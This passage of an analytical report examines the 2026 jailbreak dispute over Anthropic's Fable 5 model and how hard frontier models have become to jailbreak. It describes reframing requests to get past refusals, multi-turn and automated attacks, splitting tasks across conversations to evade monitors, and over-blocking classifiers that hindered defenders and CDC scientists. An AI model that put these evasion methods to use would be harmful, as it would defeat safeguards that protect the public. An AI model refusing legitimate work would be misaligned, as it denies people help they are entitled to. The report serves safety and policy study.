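Officials believed the method unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. They also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. An official said the order left out other companies' models because none was as capable as Mythos, Nolan reports.

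This is a reasonable concern even if the researchers obtained nothing dangerous. Someone who finds a way round a safeguard may stop well before using everything it blocks. Anthropic itself had spent two months warning that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong protection. On the evening of 12 June, the government could not have known how far Amazon's method would go with harder code.

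The government also had complaints besides the jailbreak. It had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the order arose partly from suspicion that a group linked to China had used the model. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this with it. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5's launch. Amazon's report may therefore have affected the timing of the order more than the decision to issue it.

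Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export controls, questioned whether the order had an objective security basis.

### Did Amazon's method break anything?

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model.

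Moussouris went further and argued that there had been no bypass, because the requests were ordinary defensive work. In her view, Anthropic could not stop the model from doing such work without making it worse at repairing code. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although most had not read the report.

The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the guardrails meant to keep people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks were "bypassed within days". His post is two sentences long and does not distinguish narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. It fairly describes what a user would see, since the model refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers asked differently. But it does not show that anyone could have carried out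 a cyberattack this way.

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block, which helps explain the disagreement. It has four categories, and Amazon's experiment falls into three of them:

| Category | What the classifiers should do | Closest part of Amazon's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Allow it | Repairing simple or already known flaws |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a precaution | Finding flaws that other models can find |
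| High-risk dual use | Block it | Writing code that exploits a flaw |
| Prohibited | Block it | None |

Moussouris's description fits the first row best. The one demonstration of an attack seems to belong in the third row, so Fable 5 probably produced something that Anthropic meant to block, even if it was harmless in this case. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the demonstration. A script that tests whether a repair has closed a security hole will often try to exploit it, which may be why the same output could look like a test to one reader and an attack to another.

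The comparison with weaker models also leaves open whether the method was dangerous. Amazon's researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, so it is not surprising that other models could find them. A better test would apply the method to problems that usually only Mythos-class models can solve, such as the Firefox test. The government's concern would have been misplaced if Fable 5 then succeeded about as often as Opus 4.8, but justified if it came close to Mythos 5's 88.4%, though for a reason that Amazon's report did not demonstrate. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it describes only the comparison on Amazon's examples.

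### The return on 1 July

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations, including federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

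Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases and the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the researchers disagreed with the head of their department, who had considered the safeguards inadequate.

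The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Security workers had joked on launch day that Fable 5 refused basic defensive tasks, and the classifier made this problem worse. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries keep working. She had predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would weaken the model for defence, and the extra false alarms partly support her prediction. How much defence suffered is harder to say, because Anthropic did not give the number of false alarms and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can do much of the same work.

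As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It scores a method on four axes:

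| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | Gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or stays secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

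The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The levels are called informational, low, medium, high and critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the method, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the method gets CJS-0.

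One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high and the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

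Amazon's method gets CJS-0 on the same scale if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did and the capability gain is therefore zero. The method might have scored fairly high on the other axes, since it worked on more than one flaw and is not hard to think of, but those scores do not count when the gain is zero.

Measuring capability gain keeps a developer or government from overreacting to a harmless answer, but the result depends on what the person reporting the jailbreak chose to try. A careful researcher will often test a method on old flaws to avoid creating a new danger, and any method tested only on old flaws will score CJS-0, however powerful it is. The developer should therefore try the method on harder problems before accepting that score. An outside body should check the score too, because a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product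 has an interest in low numbers. Anthropic's partners Amazon, Microsoft and Google share that interest because they also sell access to AI models.

### Why the tests did not prevent the dispute

Before the launch, testers succeeded only if they got the model to complete a harmful task. Amazon's method would probably not have won a prize in the bounty, because repairing code and testing the repairs was not an attack. After the launch, people called it a jailbreak when the model did something it had just refused to do. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but because the new standard was looser, the government could infer very little from that result about what it would hear in the first week.

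The testers had still seen signs of the same weakness. Participants in the public bounty had found two narrow jailbreaks for the simpler tasks, which also had legitimate uses, partly by reframing their requests. ALICE had found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Anthropic published both findings on launch day, so its testing had caught this kind of exploit. The company expected narrow jailbreaks and had decided to accept them.

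Anthropic's caution may have increased the number of jailbreaks, because every harmless request that Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution gives users something else to get round. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 dangerous kinds of request, and users find a wording that gets through for 2% of them. That makes two jailbreaks. If the developer also blocks 900 harmless kinds of request and the same share gets through, there will be 20 jailbreaks, 18 of them harmless. Anyone who only counted jailbreaks would think the more cautious system was ten times weaker.

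Anthropic's main mistake was probably misjudging how officials would react to a narrow jailbreak. Willison (2026) points out that decision-makers without technical knowledge had heard for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous. Some of those warnings came from Anthropic. The company and the government had not agreed beforehand which kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic argued that the standard behind the order would stop every developer from releasing new models. That seems right, since AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system its earlier report covered.

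The dispute also cut short the best test of Anthropic's forecast that its classifiers would hold up for several days, because Fable 5 was suspended after less than four days of public access. On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but the public had been unable to use the model for most of that month. More powerful methods also existed by then. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that AISI had developed one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February for models whose internal workings an attacker cannot see. Trajectory Labs had spent about five days trying it on Fable 5's safeguards, getting some answers to single questions and making limited progress on longer tasks.

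When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, and said it would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Results from the programme are hard to find. A count of reports at each severity level would show whether outsiders were finding mostly harmless workarounds or methods that Anthropic's testers should have found before June.

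## Are AI systems becoming harder to exploit?

The best-defended AI models have become much harder to exploit since 2024, at least for the most dangerous requests, as measured by the effort each exploit takes. Other models can still be exploited with methods that anyone can copy from the internet. Effort is a better measure than the time to the first exploit, which depends on how many people are trying. A jailbreaker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 within two days of its launch, and users had broken Tay within a day ten years earlier, but these similar times do not mean that safeguards have failed to improve.

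### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI records how long its expert red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. Its trends report compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. The team took 10 minutes to find one that got the older model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the newer model. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

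Part of that increase arose because the team broke the older model with a publicly known jailbreak but had to develop a new one for the newer model. Without a published method, they might have needed hours to break the older model too. Blocking known methods is real progress, but the comparison does not show that new methods have become 40 times as hard to invent.

The rise in hours needed to break a model may understate how much the safeguards improved, because the testing team also improved, and better attackers need fewer hours to break the same model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks.

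AISI's results from 2026 are mixed. Its testers spent just over two days on Fable 5 and did not reliably get it to produce a complete cyberattack. But OpenAI reported that the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI gave the testers help that an ordinary attacker would not get, including the private reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of its rules, so these times can't be compared with the seven hours for biology.

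### Strong in one subject, weak in another

The same model can be hard to exploit for one purpose and easy for another. Davies describes a model that his team jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse and in about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This helps explain why a system card can report strong safeguards while users post screenshots of offensive answers. Developers build some classifiers for a single subject, and requests about biological weapons may be easier to block than most because fewer innocent users ask for similar help.

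Developers differ too. Davies says that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to exploit. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the contest it ran with Gray Swan. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort and money companies put into defences. A more capable model can even be easier to exploit if it can interpret a language or code that the classifier guarding it cannot.

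OpenAI's newer models fit this pattern. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of them, refused 87.5% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

The bounty company 0DIN tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The government suspended Fable 5 before the test was finished, so 0DIN calls 11 a minimum.

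0DIN sells a tool that scans for such weaknesses, which gives it a reason to stress that old attacks still work. But its figures show a large improvement by Anthropic, so commercial interest alone does not explain them well. A bigger problem is that such a catalogue consists of attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers can then train new models to resist them. A newer model will therefore tend to do better on old attacks than on new ones.

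OpenAI's fixed tests have a similar weakness because the prompts were designed to beat its older models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that half.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. The models resisted most attacks. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked, while those that adapted to the model's replies succeeded most often. Anthropic seems to have blocked many old tricks without stopping attackers who learn from failed attempts.

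DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download, did not block a well-known jailbreak in its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested the model for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes' effort. Two other methods took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

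### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI has also measured effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They tried these attacks on requests for help with five subjects: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject.

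| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound, like one from the rule of three, so spending $14,000 would not necessarily produce a jailbreak. The $58 figure for Grok applies only if the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, but an expert could find a jailbreak with far fewer tries. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

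Newer models were not always harder to exploit. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 even though AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.6 within hours. The automatic graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, and the researchers did not assess whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

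### Attacks spread over several messages

Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells security products, found that safeguards look much stronger when an attacker sends only one message. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes a test of 15 models with roughly 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several messages. The table gives some of the attack success rates reported by SiliconANGLE (2026) and DIGIT.

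| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |

In results Cisco published in May 2026, GPT-5.4 did about as well as the Claude models against single messages but clearly worse in longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in longer conversations, at 7.9%. The results compare models with each other and don't show a trend, but they show that a model that improves on single-message tests may still be vulnerable to a patient attacker.

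In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline success rate of 88% matches Cisco's May result for Grok 4.1 Fast, not for any of those three chatbots. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from a textbook fact to a production method. Constantin adds that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so a safeguard too weak to stop a patient attacker can evidently still hinder scientists.

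### What developers can do after launch

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep improving its defences after launch. OpenAI screens every GPT-5.6 conversation in two stages for dangerous biology and cybersecurity content, much as Anthropic screens Fable 5 conversations for cyberattacks. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases.

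A monitor that misses a fifth of the cyber cases can still catch someone planning a serious attack, because that person usually needs many answers. If it had an 80.6% chance of catching each dangerous request, independently of the others, three in a row would escape less than 1% of the time. A universal jailbreak undermines this protection, because a method that gets past the monitor once will probably work again.

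Accounts that repeatedly set off the monitor may face closer scrutiny, stricter blocking, suspension, or a ban. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest. If an attacker can open or steal another account, a ban only slows them down.

Attackers can also split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations. Developers need records to notice this, which is one reason to retain business customers' data, as Anthropic began doing for 30 days with Fable 5. Retention reduces customers' privacy, and OpenAI promises some customers that it will not keep their data. OpenAI describes a related difficulty with its system for catching agents that exceed their instructions. When nothing links the requests, the system can check each one but cannot reconstruct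 the whole conversation or pause it automatically.

Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can retrain its classifiers to block it. Anthropic can also make its classifiers more cautious. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best one, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI also worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

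Fixing a jailbreak depends on someone reporting it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need effective channels for outside researchers to report weaknesses, because the developers' own staff cannot find enough of them.

### Models that nobody can recall

None of these defences works on a model that people have downloaded. Each user runs a separate copy, so the developer cannot see conversations or ban accounts. Users can switch off any classifier that comes with the model, and they can cheaply train the model to stop refusing. The developer can publish a repaired version, but the old copies will still work.

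DeepSeek-V4-Pro is available through DeepSeek's online service and as a download. Struppek and colleagues attacked it through the online service, where DeepSeek could still block the old jailbreak, but the company cannot block it in copies people have downloaded.

Developers of downloadable models therefore have to do more before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so a jailbreak unlocks less. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well in downloadable models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

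AISI also found that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Strong safeguards on a closed model may delay misuse by only a few months. AISI argues the delay is still valuable because defenders can use this "adaptation buffer" to prepare.

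### Does more effort mean fewer successful attackers?

Making jailbreaks harder to find stops people who would give up after ten minutes, but not necessarily people who copy someone else's method. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 100 people use it, the search time averages about four minutes per person.

How quickly the developer blocks a shared jailbreak matters as much as how hard it was to find. Suppose attackers publish new jailbreaks at random times, and each works until the developer blocks it. If a is the average number working at any moment, the chance that at least one is working is 1 − e^(−a).

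| New jailbreaks shared per month | Each blocked after 30 days | Each blocked after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 | 63% | 10% |

If jailbreaks become ten times as hard to find but take a month to block, someone who copies shared jailbreaks still has a working one 63% of the time. Blocking them within three days as well reduces this to 10%. Jailbreaks for a downloaded model are never blocked, so a single shared one keeps working permanently. These figures leave out jailbreaks that criminals keep to themselves, which may work for much longer.

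It also leaves out people who switch to another model. In July 2026, an attacker who failed with Fable 5 could have tried Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI's software could break for $58. Fable 5's safeguards therefore mainly prevent misuse that requires abilities weaker models lack. Some people may not need a jailbreak. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes tests in which the company Alice posed as lone attackers interested in biological weapons and explosives, and argues that ordinary conversation is often enough to obtain dangerous answers.

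AI can now do much of the work of finding exploits. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, automatically produces universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, hours of expert work will become a poorer measure of how hard an exploit is to find, and computing costs a better one. Developers use similar tools for defence. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* that OpenAI used its automated attacker to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection.

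The developer has some advantages over attackers. It sees more of its own system, and an attacker's automated search may trigger so many blocks that the developer bans the account. But an attacker can practise on a downloaded model, where nobody is watching, and then try the most promising methods on a closed model.

Hours and dollars don't measure how many people obtained dangerous help. A developer could estimate that number by searching its stored conversations each time someone reports a new jailbreak and counting the accounts that had already used it.
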